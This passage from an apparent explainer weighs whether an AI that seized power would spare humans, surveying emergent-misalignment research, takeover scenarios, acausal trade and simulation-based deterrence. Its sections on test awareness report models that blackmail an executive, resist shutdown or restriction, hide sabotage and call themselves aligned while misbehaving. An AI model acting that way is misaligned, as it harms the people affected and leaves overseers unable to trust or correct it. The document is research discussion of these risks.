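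Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined the internal activity of four models to find out where the bad behaviour comes from. They used a tool that separates this activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable. Training on harmful examples had strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Turning up a single feature could make a normal model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers, and turning features the other way in a corrupted model could bring it almost back to normal.

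They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Further training on those stories didn't reliably corrupt a model, but training on questions and answers made from the same material did. Apparently, a model has to learn to answer as the villain.

These results are evidence against the idea that a language model which goes wrong becomes indifferent to people. An AI that wants to enslave humanity might treat people horribly, but it has a reason not to exterminate them all, because it wants subjects or victims. This is closer to Christiano's worry about AIs that want things for people that people don't want for themselves. Researchers also reversed the change easily, which suggests that the considerate assistant was still somewhere in the model.

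Emergent misalignment is limited evidence about how an AI that took over would behave. It comes from training a model on examples of harmful behaviour, which naturally evoke harmful characters. An AI that took over might instead have become misaligned through years of reward for finishing difficult tasks. That process need not draw on any character from a story, and it could give the AI goals that no villain in human writing has.

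We also can't learn what a corrupted model is like just by asking it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes versions of a single model trained on six different datasets. Some behaved badly, said they were misaligned and endorsed their own harmful answers, while others behaved badly at high rates but described themselves as aligned.

### Models that suspect a test

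In all of these experiments, the model may realise it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as a key issue in tests of alignment, because models that recognise a test may change their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. It would be rash to rule out that suspicion of a test caused the restraint, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because a model inclined to blackmail might also be more inclined to treat the situation as real.

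Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless in every evaluation and act differently once in use. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment and gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason.

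Researchers often detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. For this reason, Apollo wants outside testers to be able to examine models' internal workings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

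Models can behave badly even when they suspect a test. Two of the three models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues saved called almost every scenario a test but still resisted being shut down or restricted. Telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and four of the eight where it didn't. Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading if the model is playing along with what it takes to be a story. Awareness of testing could therefore make models look either better or worse than they are, but it casts more doubt on good results, because a model trying to gain people's trust would have a reason to behave well in tests.

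Even a test that completely fooled the model would leave out the most important situation, in which the AI has already taken over. Nobody could then correct or replace it, and it would presumably know that. In every experiment so far, humans have still been in charge.

### From present models to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's good behaviour now tells us little about how a superintelligence would treat people. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn against concluding that an AI which acts nice 95% of the time is 95% nice. A present model chooses among a few familiar actions, and many different motives would lead it to choose the kind one. A superintelligence could reshape the world, and would have options that no training example covered. An AI with drives something like curiosity and conservationism might look humane in the laboratory and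 later satisfy both drives in ways that had nothing to do with human flourishing.

We can express part of their argument as a calculation. Suppose we start with even odds that a model has some real concern for people. If it does, we might expect it to pass its developers' tests 95% of the time. If it doesn't, it might still pass 80% of the time, because developers keep training until a model behaves well, whatever its motives. When it passes, the odds that it has real concern become

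0.95 : 0.80,

and the probability rises only from 50% to about 54%. A thousand more tests won't add much if the same training produced all the good results.

The best reply is that some of the evidence comes from behaviour developers didn't ask for. Presumably nobody trained a coding agent to save a clinic's notes by disobeying an order. If a model with real concern for people would do that 30% of the time and one without it 10% of the time, seeing it happen raises the probability that the model has real concern from 50% to 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and Zhang and colleagues note that protecting people is hard to tell apart from protecting a task when the task is to serve those people. But behaviour that developers didn't ask for is still the best place to look for motives, and some of it looks like concern for people.

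Yudkowsky and Soares also mostly argue that present behaviour doesn't show that an AI would create a good future, which seems right. But caring slightly about human life is a much lower standard. An AI could fail most tests of good character and still meet it, just as most murderers would presumably not want to kill everyone.

On the other hand, the good results matter less once we assume a takeover. We should then picture an AI whose training failed badly enough for it to take over, rather than one strongly averse to seizing power, like the larger models in the forced-choice experiments. One commenter on the debate thought the two sides were divided mainly over what kind of failure that would be. An AI that had learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted would probably still care somewhat about people, but one that had acquired an unrelated goal and pretended to share theirs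 might place no value on human survival.

The failures researchers have seen in language models look mostly like the first kind. Models overreact to a threat, protect the wrong person, play a villain from a story or take an assigned goal too far, all of which are recognisably human failures. That seems a fair reason to doubt that a close descendant of today's models would almost certainly place no value on people if it took over. It is a much weaker reason if Byrnes is right that future AI will not learn by imitating people, because such an AI would have little in common with the models in these experiments.

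## Would slight care last, and would humans want what it gave them?

Suppose an AI takes over and cares slightly about people, perhaps because it learned to from human writing. That care would have to survive the AI's own thinking about its values, and perhaps competition with other AIs, before it could do humans any lasting good. People would also have to find the AI's idea of helping them tolerable.

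### Thinking kindness over

People change their values by thinking about them. Someone who loves dogs may come to object to factory farming, and someone who stops believing in God may stop fasting. Writers on the subject call this process reflection. An AI could take it much further, because it might think far faster than we do and be able to rewrite its own mind. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if a young AI had something like slight care, they mostly wouldn't expect that care to survive.

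Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a fuller argument for this in reply to Christiano. He finds it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would share our idea of caring about what existing creatures want. He doubts the idea would hold up under much harder thinking. He argues that we favour creatures that exist over those that could exist, though the existing ones have no special merit except that they came first. An AI without that bias might prefer to be kind to beings it could create. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving no special consideration to the creatures alive in 2022.

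He also expects that an AI with some concern for human-like things would prefer an exaggerated version of them. Biologists call such an exaggerated version a superstimulus. Some birds, for example, will leave their own egg to sit on a bigger painted one. Habryka speculates that a language model's superstimulus might be a mind much better suited to producing internet text than any living person.

An AI that made this change wouldn't feel that it had become harsh. Habryka compares it to modern people, who do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked by this, but we don't feel we have abandoned part of our values, because we no longer think such beings exist. Habryka expects a superintelligence to find the concepts "agent", "existing" and "preferences" similarly confused.

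The comparison with gods only partly fits. People stopped caring for gods when they stopped believing in them, but an AI would hardly stop believing in humans, who could go on talking to it. Concern can also survive a complete change of theory. Doctors gave up the idea that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, but they still wanted their patients to live. The painted egg example, however, doesn't depend on disbelief, because a bird can see its own egg and still prefer the painted one.

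Christiano took Habryka to be making a prediction about people, and he disagreed with it. He doesn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had enough time to reflect. Even that much loss might not matter. If an AI began by giving a millionth of its resources to kindness and lost 99% of it, it would still give

10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸,

which is ten times the billionth that could preserve the Earth. Slight care is therefore fairly safe if it only gets weaker, but not if the AI replaces it with concern for something else.

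Greenblatt also found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would want to end the lives of people who wished to keep living. He thought he might want to end copies of himself if the resources had a better use, but said this was partly because he would accept that now.

One commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would protect that kindness, because an agent wouldn't start revising its values if it could predict that it would end up with horrifying ones. This is an application of instrumental convergence. Almost any agent has a reason to preserve its goals, since a later version without them wouldn't pursue them. People usually cite this as a danger because it gives a misaligned AI a reason to resist correction, but it would also protect whatever care the AI had. Removing that care would free only about a billionth of the AI's resources.

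Habryka answered that the process needn't seem horrifying to the AI. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have come to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. Their reasoning seemed fine to them, but it horrifies him. An AI could similarly approve of every step in its reasoning and reach a conclusion that we would find terrible.

Goal preservation therefore works better for values that an AI understands clearly than for vague ones. If an AI knew that it wanted living humans to stay alive, it could make sure that its successors wanted the same. If it only had a warm feeling towards creatures like us, it would have to decide what the feeling was about, and Habryka's argument applies to that decision.

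The timing of reflection may matter as much as its result. An AI would have to decide what to do about humans early, before its industry made the planet unlivable. If it wasn't yet sure what its kindness meant, it would have a reason to keep people alive in the meantime, since killing them would be hard to undo. Similarly, Greenblatt expects many agents to make deals and commitments before they finish reflecting, so preferences that wouldn't survive reflection could still have a large effect.

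But an AI might do centuries' worth of philosophy in its first week. If it took longer, humans could survive the takeover and die decades later when the AI changed its mind. One contributor to the debate expects a significant share of bad cases to involve something like a physics experiment whose results disrupt the AI's basic concepts and lead it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

### Selection among AIs and their successors

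If many AIs share power and build new ones, care for humans could disappear without any single AI's values changing. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong contributor, compares this to natural selection. AIs will differ in how much they care about humans and how careful they are about what they build. Those that are better at seizing resources and more inclined to build successors like themselves will become more common. After many generations, the AIs in charge will have whatever values spread best early on. Caring about humans doesn't help an AI spread, and Tyre thinks competition is particularly likely to eliminate care that is slight to begin with.

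Raemon, another LessWrong contributor, argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) that this could happen even after a much gentler start than a takeover. Raemon supposes that the early AIs are moderately nice, that defences against runaway machines work, and that everyone agrees to protect the Earth. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die out, give up their humanity or upload under doubtful consent within 10 to 80 years. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves easily, and a single lineage that wants to spread as widely as possible is enough to threaten the Earth. Once such AIs have used up the rest of the solar system, the Earth is the only untouched matter left nearby.

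To show how the temptation builds, Raemon describes playing Factorio, a video game in which a stranded engineer builds an industrial economy on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures, and travelled far to find oil that wasn't under one of their colonies. Pollution from the factories made the creatures attack anyway. By then the nearest colony was small enough to destroy easily, and Raemon could even rationalize destroying it as merciful, because so many creatures were dying in the attacks. Raemon held back, but came away with some sense of how empires behave.

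A game can't show what AIs will do, but Raemon also gives examples from history, including the division of Africa among European countries and the sale of opium to a country too weak to stop it. Another example is the expansion of the United States across North America. Settlers kept taking land, and once the government's control was secure, it made some attempts to return a little, mostly poor land. That looks like what slight care might lead to under competitive pressure, although Native Americans did survive.

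The pressure would depend on whether caring for humans used a small share of an AI's income or made it wait. Suppose two AIs double their industry every year, and one of them spends a billionth of its income on people. After a thousand years of growth, its industry would be smaller by a factor of

e^(−1000 × ln 2 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9999993,

so it would have fallen behind by less than one part in a million. Selection could hardly act on such a small difference. But if the AI stopped building for a month at the start to move people into shelters, its industry would be smaller by a factor of

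2^(−1/12) ≈ 0.94.

If industry doubled every year, an AI that waited a month would fall 6% behind a rival that didn't wait. If industry doubled every month, it would fall 50% behind. A lone AI would lose only about one part in 60 billion of its reachable resources by waiting a month, so an AI that cared easily enough about people to spare them when it had no rival could care far too little to spare them in a race.

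Greenblatt accepts this. In an all-out race, he says, an AI that gave only a millionth or a billionth of its weight to people might be unable to spare the resources to save them. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would come to some agreement before their industry boiled the oceans. Without one, a caring AI's own restraint wouldn't keep the planet cool while its rivals kept building, so its shelters would have to withstand whatever those rivals did.

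### Agreements, a single ruler and patience

Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to avoid this sort of competition. They might check each other's code before making a deal, or merge into one AI that pursued an agreed mixture of their aims. This would help humans only if at least some early AIs cared slightly about humans and reached an agreement before many generations of selection removed that care. Raemon thinks they could have very little time, because a one-year delay could mean hundreds or thousands of years of experience for the AIs. Some AIs might also care about humans but not mind whether their successors did, so they would have no reason to join an agreement to preserve that care.

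Agreements work only with agents that would prefer to stop competing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Suppose two AIs are racing to settle the universe, and each could burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If both want galaxies to do something with them, they will agree not to burn them. But an AI that values only growth and consumption, which Carlsmith calls a "locust", has nothing to gain from this deal, because it wants to burn galaxies.

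The usual answer is to stop anyone from creating locusts or to keep them from growing powerful. That takes intense control over everyone else, which Carlsmith also finds frightening. He adds that evolution would push AIs somewhat towards becoming locusts, because an AI that values power for its own sake may have an advantage over one that has to remember what the power is for.

Slight care would probably last longest if a single AI pulled far enough ahead to rule alone, though people often consider this the most frightening kind of takeover. That AI would face no competition that selected against its care, and would only have to keep its copies and successors from drifting away from its values. But humans would then depend entirely on whether that AI cared about them at all. If there were many AIs, it's more likely that at least one would care, and if they could make binding agreements, it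 could offer the others something in return for leaving people alone.

Patience could also protect an AI's values. Tyre notes that an AI with a very long view could compete as ruthlessly as its rivals and postpone anything it cared about until it was safe. Greenblatt makes much the same point in reply, saying that any AI that mostly cares about long-run power will do whatever keeps it competitive, and can still care slightly about humans. Carlsmith calls the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption, which he takes from an essay by Christiano. The assumption is that a well-meaning agent can copy everything a ruthless one does to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them at the end.

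This is a good argument that slight care could survive competition, but it doesn't show that people could. They would need help at the beginning, when factories were going up all over the Earth. An AI that copied its most ruthless rival for a million years would still care about people afterward, but none would be left to help unless it had at least stored scans of their brains. Carlsmith himself mentions the need to protect frail biological humans as a weakness that other agents wouldn't share.

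Competition might preserve something that looks like kindness, since cooperation is often useful. In the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, one participant argued that a sufficiently clever AI could work out when to cooperate as easily as it could work out quantum mechanics, without liking anybody. Another replied that friendship leads to cooperation, rather than the other way round. The difference would matter to humans after a takeover, because an AI that cooperated only when useful would have no reason to cooperate with people who had nothing to offer.

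### Care of the wrong kind

Suppose the care lasts. Soares accepts that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he objects that "satisfying their preferences" could mean almost anything, including giving people what they say they want, what they choose in practice, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He asks, for example, whether a pseudokind AI should let a baby grow up, given that the baby has no view on the matter and will become a different person if it does.

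In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several kinds of care that could go wrong. They don't always say whether anyone would survive, but we can usually work it out.

| How the AI cares for people | What goes wrong | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| It grants any wish, within a small budget | Somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity | Nobody |
| It keeps people apart and grants their wishes | Most ruin their minds or their lives | The careful and thoughtful |
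| It preserves humans but edits them | They become whatever the AI finds more agreeable | Everyone in body, perhaps nobody as the same person |
| It governs by the values of the 2020s | People grow wiser over tens of thousands of years, but the rules never change | Everyone |
| It counts nearly all living things equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals | Unclear |
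| It uploads everyone and leaves them alone | The first to master the simulated world rule it until the stars die out | Everyone, as uploads |

They offer these as examples, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to get even this far. The list is better evidence that we would dislike such an AI's care than that it would kill us all. Of the examples, only granting unlimited wishes clearly leads to extinction. Editing people without their consent would also count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition if it turned everyone into a very different person.

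Humans might survive under an AI that gave every animal equal weight, even though almost none of its concern would go to them. The world's soil holds some 400 quintillion nematodes, about 50 billion for every human. To keep them alive, the AI would have to keep the soil cool and damp, which would rule out boiling the oceans and could leave the planet habitable for people too.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on a small preference for preserving humans. If they could, people who want to preserve nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would presumably want to make its own improvements. Even an AI with every human value except the love of novelty might make us repeat a single best day for ever, although they don't think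 that outcome is plausible.

Soares doubts that an AI would spend even a trillionth of its resources on giving humans what they wanted if it could spend the same amount on something similar that it liked more. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow up and learn the meaning of friendship. He thinks humans who say they respect the wishes of weaker creatures nearly always want to influence what those creatures become.

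Commenters on Greenblatt's estimates suggested that an AI's weak preferences might be for something other than human welfare. One thought that an AI whose training had partly worked would probably end up with crude simulations of people who constantly praised its work. Another said that an AI with weak preferences about the Earth could want to maximise its economy, save its ecosystem, or fill it with rewarding tasks for a personal assistant. Greenblatt agreed that such preferences were possible, but replied that an AI could usually satisfy them and still keep people alive somewhere else using very few resources. His reply covers cases where the AI needs only the planet, but not those where it would use the people themselves as raw material.

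### Would the AI ask first?

Christiano thinks Soares makes helping people sound much harder than it is, since helpers normally try something else when the people they are helping object. He admits that some utilitarians might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thinks this is peculiar to utilitarians. A commenter added that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out, is so simple and deeply rooted that almost any measure of human desires would detect it.

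Soares replied that people might not object until it was too late. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. Many teenagers, he said, have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if they could. An AI that gave humans power before they were wise enough to use it could ruin them just by doing what they asked. He suspects that humans would make the same mistake with aliens unless they first worked out what the aliens would want after careful reflection, and that they would be tempted to bias the answer towards human ideals.

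A commenter on Greenblatt's notes described aliens whose wishes humans might not want to defer to at all. The aliens are conscious and can have fun, but their morality tells them to build a machine that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to any interference. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention anyway. That seems likely, and it shows that our respect for others' wishes has limits. But the humans would be intervening to keep the aliens' children alive, so the example is an odd precedent for an AI that kills people out of a distorted kind of care.

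Soares is probably right that an AI could leave us badly off by giving us what we asked for, but it is less clear that this would cause extinction. A parent who never refuses a child anything may ruin the child's life, but most such children survive. Humans would die out this way only if the AI gave them enough power to destroy themselves and then let them do it. One participant suggested that an agent that cares about someone's wishes can also care about how that person would want to revise them. Such an AI could refuse the more dangerous requests, or make people wait before granting them.

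Soares acknowledged some of this. He thought it much less likely that most minds would care about what humans would want on reflection than that they would care about human preferences in some sense. His main guess was still that we would end up dead because there are so many ways to care about weak agents, but he hadn't tried to put a probability on this and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

### When survival would be worse than death

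Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, suggested to Christiano that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of spite or love of power. Dai thought that, from a human's purely selfish point of view, it might therefore be better for a misaligned AI to kill everyone than to act on its whole mixture of desires.

Dai also worried that, after a long discussion of kindness, people would take Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions to mean a 50% chance of a small utopia, where everyone now alive has a long and happy life on a trillionth of the universe. That could look like a good bet to someone who expects to die of old age if AI development stops. Christiano replied that he had said plainly that humans would lose control of the future. He also thought that a 50% chance of death was practically as alarming as 95%, and a much more reasonable best guess.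 Another participant pointed out that a trillionth of kindness wouldn't guarantee a utopia, because the AI could have stronger preferences about humans that conflicted with that kindness.

Dai's preference can make sense even if cruelty is unlikely. Suppose we give death a value of 0, a decent life after the takeover a value of 1, and a terrible one a value of −k. If there is a chance q that survival would be terrible, surviving is better than dying on average only if

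(1 − q) − qk > 0, which means k < (1 − q)/q.

If q is 5%, survival is better than death only if k is less than 19. Anyone who thinks endless torment would be a hundred times as bad as a decent life is good should therefore prefer death, even though 95% of the survivors' futures would be decent. Someone who thinks q is one in a thousand should prefer survival unless k is at least 999.

Christiano thinks q is small. Spite could have helped our ancestors, since a reputation for revenge deters attacks, but he doesn't see what an AI would gain from it in training. If an AI learned to make threats, he expects it would use them as a tool rather than come to enjoy carrying them out. He also doubts that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of vast suffering, and isn't sure it increases that risk at all. Dai suggests that training might produce spite anyway if developers train AIs against one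 another to make them more competitive, or try to teach them a sense of justice, which in humans often includes a wish to see wrongdoers punished.

Language models have another possible source of cruelty, because they learn from human writing whether or not it helps them with a task. The models that said AIs should enslave humans after being trained on insecure code had not been rewarded for saying so. In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an AI that picked up preferences from everything it read would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things humans speak fondly of. Models do have such biases, because most people write more fondly of Heaven and developers reward models for being considerate. These biases make kindness more likely than cruelty, but an AI could still have some of each. The kindness wouldn't cancel out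 the cruelty, because an AI with enough resources could give most people pleasant lives and still treat a few cruelly.

### Why an AI might not bother to be cruel

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that an active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, adds about an 8% chance of a great many deaths after a takeover and a 4% chance of extinction. Such a wish could arise because humans are so prominent in AI training. An AI rewarded for particular human reactions, for instance, might come to want people kept in a fixed state that produces those reactions. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably move away from this on reflection and endorse something less specific than putting most people now alive into a particular condition. It might find that newly built minds gave it the reactions it wanted more reliably than humans did.

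That is close to Habryka's argument about the painted egg, and if Greenblatt uses it to argue that an AI wouldn't be cruel, he also has to give it some weight as a reason to think the AI wouldn't be kind. If reflection replaces an interest in living humans with an interest in something more general, it could remove an AI's concern for us as well as any wish to treat us cruelly.

He could answer that kindness in Christiano's sense is already general, because it is respect for whichever weak agents exist, and after a takeover that would obviously include us. But a taste for dominating weak agents would be just as general, and it would apply to us too. So reflection alone doesn't make kindness more likely than cruelty. The better reason to expect more kindness is that developers train AIs to help people and not to hurt them. A takeover would weaken that reason by showing that some of the training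 had failed, but an AI that isn't obedient needn't be cruel.

An AI might also harm people it has no feelings about, to put pressure on someone else. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would bother to hurt such a powerless group, and threats are the one mechanism he describes. He thinks threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, because whoever made the threat would want it to be as frightening as possible. But a threat to hurt humans is useful only against someone powerful who cares what happens to them, such as a rival AI or a civilisation somewhere else.

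## Could other civilisations or possible simulators give an AI a reason to spare humans?

An AI with no kindness of its own might still spare people if it expected somebody else to give it something in return. The humans it had defeated would have nothing left to offer, but others might care about them, such as aliens, or humans in another version of history where AI development went well.

### Aliens as customers

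Soares thinks that if anyone pays for us, it will most likely be aliens in our own universe. The AI could scan people's brains, store the scans and sell them to the first civilisation that wanted them. Matolcsi reasons that any aliens spreading through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would have reached the Earth by now. Even if the AI and the aliens travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, the AI would wait some 50 million years for a buyer. Scans would be much easier to preserve for that long than living people, so the AI would have more reason to store people as scans than to leave them alive.

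Greenblatt's estimate for uploading everyone was a trillionth of reachable resources, which is about two billion stars. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would scan everyone only if it expected to get more than that in return. If it thought it had a one-in-ten chance of finding a buyer, the buyer would have to offer over 20 billion stars. But aliens who were only curious about humans might be content with a few thousand people, and the AI could probably scan that many without delaying anything. The prospect of a sale is therefore a better reason to expect a few human minds to survive than to expect most to. It might prevent extinction, strictly defined, even if nearly everyone died.

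Soares also expects many different buyers, few of them friendly to humans, and some might want to reshape humans to suit their own tastes. He advises anyone wondering what they will experience after a takeover to expect oblivion.

### Payment from worlds where humans succeeded

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events among particles split the world into branches where different things happen. In some branches, humans may build a superintelligence that shares their aims. Those humans might feel sorry for their counterparts in branches where a misaligned AI took over, and be willing to give up some of their own galaxies to save them.

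Nothing can travel between branches, so they couldn't send the AI anything. But they could work out what misaligned AIs other humans might have built, and do something those AIs would want, such as making paperclips. They would do this only for AIs that they predicted would spare people in return. The AI would make similar predictions about them. If both sides predicted correctly, each would get what it wanted without any communication, which is called acausal trade.

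Whether an AI would take part depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. An agent that follows *causal* decision theory considers only what its action will cause. Sparing the Earth can't cause anything in another branch, so such an AI would refuse. An agent that follows *evidential* decision theory also considers what its action is evidence for. Soares and Yudkowsky favour *logical* decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An AI that followed evidential or logical decision theory could accept the trade, as long as it also cared about paperclips in branches it would never see.

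Soares wrote his 2022 post for people who assumed that AIs of this sort would be generous. He pointed out that they would cooperate only when it got them more of what they wanted. In a game against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an AI would cheat, because the rock would do the same thing either way. The successful humans would therefore have to be able to tell which AIs would keep their side of the deal.

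We can write down when the deal is worthwhile. Suppose humans succeed in a share p of branches and pay a fraction b of their resources, while in the other branches the AI gives up a fraction c of its own. An AI that values resources equally in every branch gains if

p × b > (1 − p) × c.

If p is 20%, the successful humans have to give the AI only a little over four times what it gives up. To make up for a month's delay, which loses the AI one part in 60 billion, they would need to give it about one part in 15 billion of their wealth.

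### Could the survivors afford it?

Soares doubts that a 20% chance of success would mean humans succeed in 20% of branches. You might be 50% sure that some very long number is prime, but it is prime in every branch or in none. Similarly, we may not know whether our civilisation is competent enough to align a superintelligence, yet the answer could be the same in nearly every branch that starts from today.

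To illustrate this, he supposed that humans could succeed only through 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. They would then succeed in a share of branches equal to

(1/2)^75 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³.

Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. Even if the survivors offered everything they owned, an AI that weighed branches by their share would value the offer at between a fortieth of a star and about two and a half stars. Soares later explained that he chose 75 because that is roughly where the survivors can no longer offer enough for a star, not as an estimate of our chances.

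The limit is much stricter if sparing people delays the AI. With a delay of a month, 36 coincidences would be enough that the survivors could not compensate the AI even with everything they had. Matolcsi accepts that the trade would be difficult even if humans succeeded in one branch in a billion. By the formula above, the survivors would then have to give up a fifth of everything they had to make up for a year's delay.

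Greenblatt argued that the share of successful branches must be far larger than in Soares's illustration. He supposed that if Soares had never been born, the risk of a takeover would be higher by perhaps one part in ten billion. A little quantum randomness some 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born. So a few coincidences can change humanity's chances by about that much, which is trillions of times more than (1/2)^75. Matolcsi added that if Soares thought the outcome was as fixed as his example implied, he should stop working on AI safety and buy bed nets against malaria.

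Soares answered that working on a problem makes sense even if physics has already settled the outcome, as long as you don't know the outcome. He agreed that 75 coincidences could make a large difference over 50 years, because they could change who was born. But he argued that humans who split off from us that long ago would have a vast number of doomed populations to rescue and no special attachment to ours. Matolcsi replied that there would also be many more successful branches to rescue them, so only the ratio of successes to failures matters. That seems right if the successful humans are willing to help strangers, but Soares's objection is much stronger if they would help only near-copies of themselves.

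If humans fail almost everywhere, aliens who did better might pay instead. Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could in effect insure one another, with the successful ones paying the AIs of the others to spare their makers. Soares summed up this argument with round numbers. Suppose each civilisation would spend a millionth of its resources on such rescues, only one in a thousand succeeds, and all but a thousandth of the payment is lost to distance and other complications. Each failed civilisation would then be worth

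10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of its AI's resources, which on Greenblatt's figures is enough for uploads but not for shelters.

Soares thinks the premiums would be higher than this because the members' failures are probably correlated. If almost no civilisation at our level can align a superintelligence, we gain little by pooling our risks with theirs. He also suspects that a distant rescuer might find it simpler to run its own simulation of the people who died. One participant in the discussion was more hopeful, and guessed that there was about a 30% chance that some kind of insurance would save humanity to a substantial extent if nothing requiring fewer resources did.

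Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could create a representative sample of the AIs that humans might have built and give each kind what it wants. If a million kinds are equally likely, each gets only a millionth of the resources, but it also takes over in only a millionth of the failed branches, so both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor. Some AIs might want things that decent people couldn't supply. To an AI that loved fox-hunting above all, for example, Matolcsi would offer extra planets with robot foxes.

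A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, requires no particular deal. Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality", according to *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason alike but want different things. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of what the others choose might promote a compromise between all their values, because doing so would suggest that the others were promoting its values too. An AI that reasoned this way might spare humans because agents elsewhere value creatures like us. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* defends the idea against people who find it very weird by arguing that it starts from two reasonable ideas. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that it tells humans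 or early AIs what to do, since an agent's choices may be much more closely correlated with those of agents that share its values. Soares is also doubtful, because kind agents who wanted more flourishing civilisations could create them with the fewest resources where kind agents were already in charge, and so would have little reason to trade with a paperclip maximiser for one.

### Simulated takeovers

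An AI that followed causal decision theory would ignore offers from other branches, but it might spare people if it suspected it was in a simulation, because its simulators could reward it directly. Bostrom called this "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists anthropic capture among ways of limiting what an AI can do, alongside sealing it off from the world and setting tripwires that shut it down.

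In 2007, Nelson had suggested a way to bring this about deliberately. He imagined a rogue AI that wanted to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places and was about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it. Humans could publicly promise, long beforehand, that if they built a friendly superintelligence instead, they would have it create a copy of the rogue AI and feed the copy the same observations. They would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it relented. The original would know about the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy. In a draft from that year, Nelson assumed that a ruthless takeover was worth 1 to the AI and a merciful one 0.999. On those figures, the AI should be merciful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is the copy.

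In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had already described a similar case with a human villain, Dr Evil. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr Evil would let himself be deterred. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, later took up Nelson's idea in *Message to Any Future AI*.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes rewards instead of punishments. He suggests that humans who succeed should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that was barely able to take over the world. If this couldn't be done on computers, the humans could let life evolve on real planets under a false sky.

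When an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the humans running it would watch what the AI did. To earn the reward, the AI would have to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It would also have to rewrite itself so that it would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and do so before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. If it did all this, the humans running the simulation would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it didn't, they would stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

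Suppose sparing the Earth costs an AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if it is in a simulation. If q is the probability it gives to being in a simulation, it should spare people when

10q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/11.

A probability of just over 9% is enough. After rewriting itself, the AI could conquer the universe. It would become increasingly confident that its world was real, since nobody would bother to simulate so many galaxies, but by then it could no longer harm the people on Earth.

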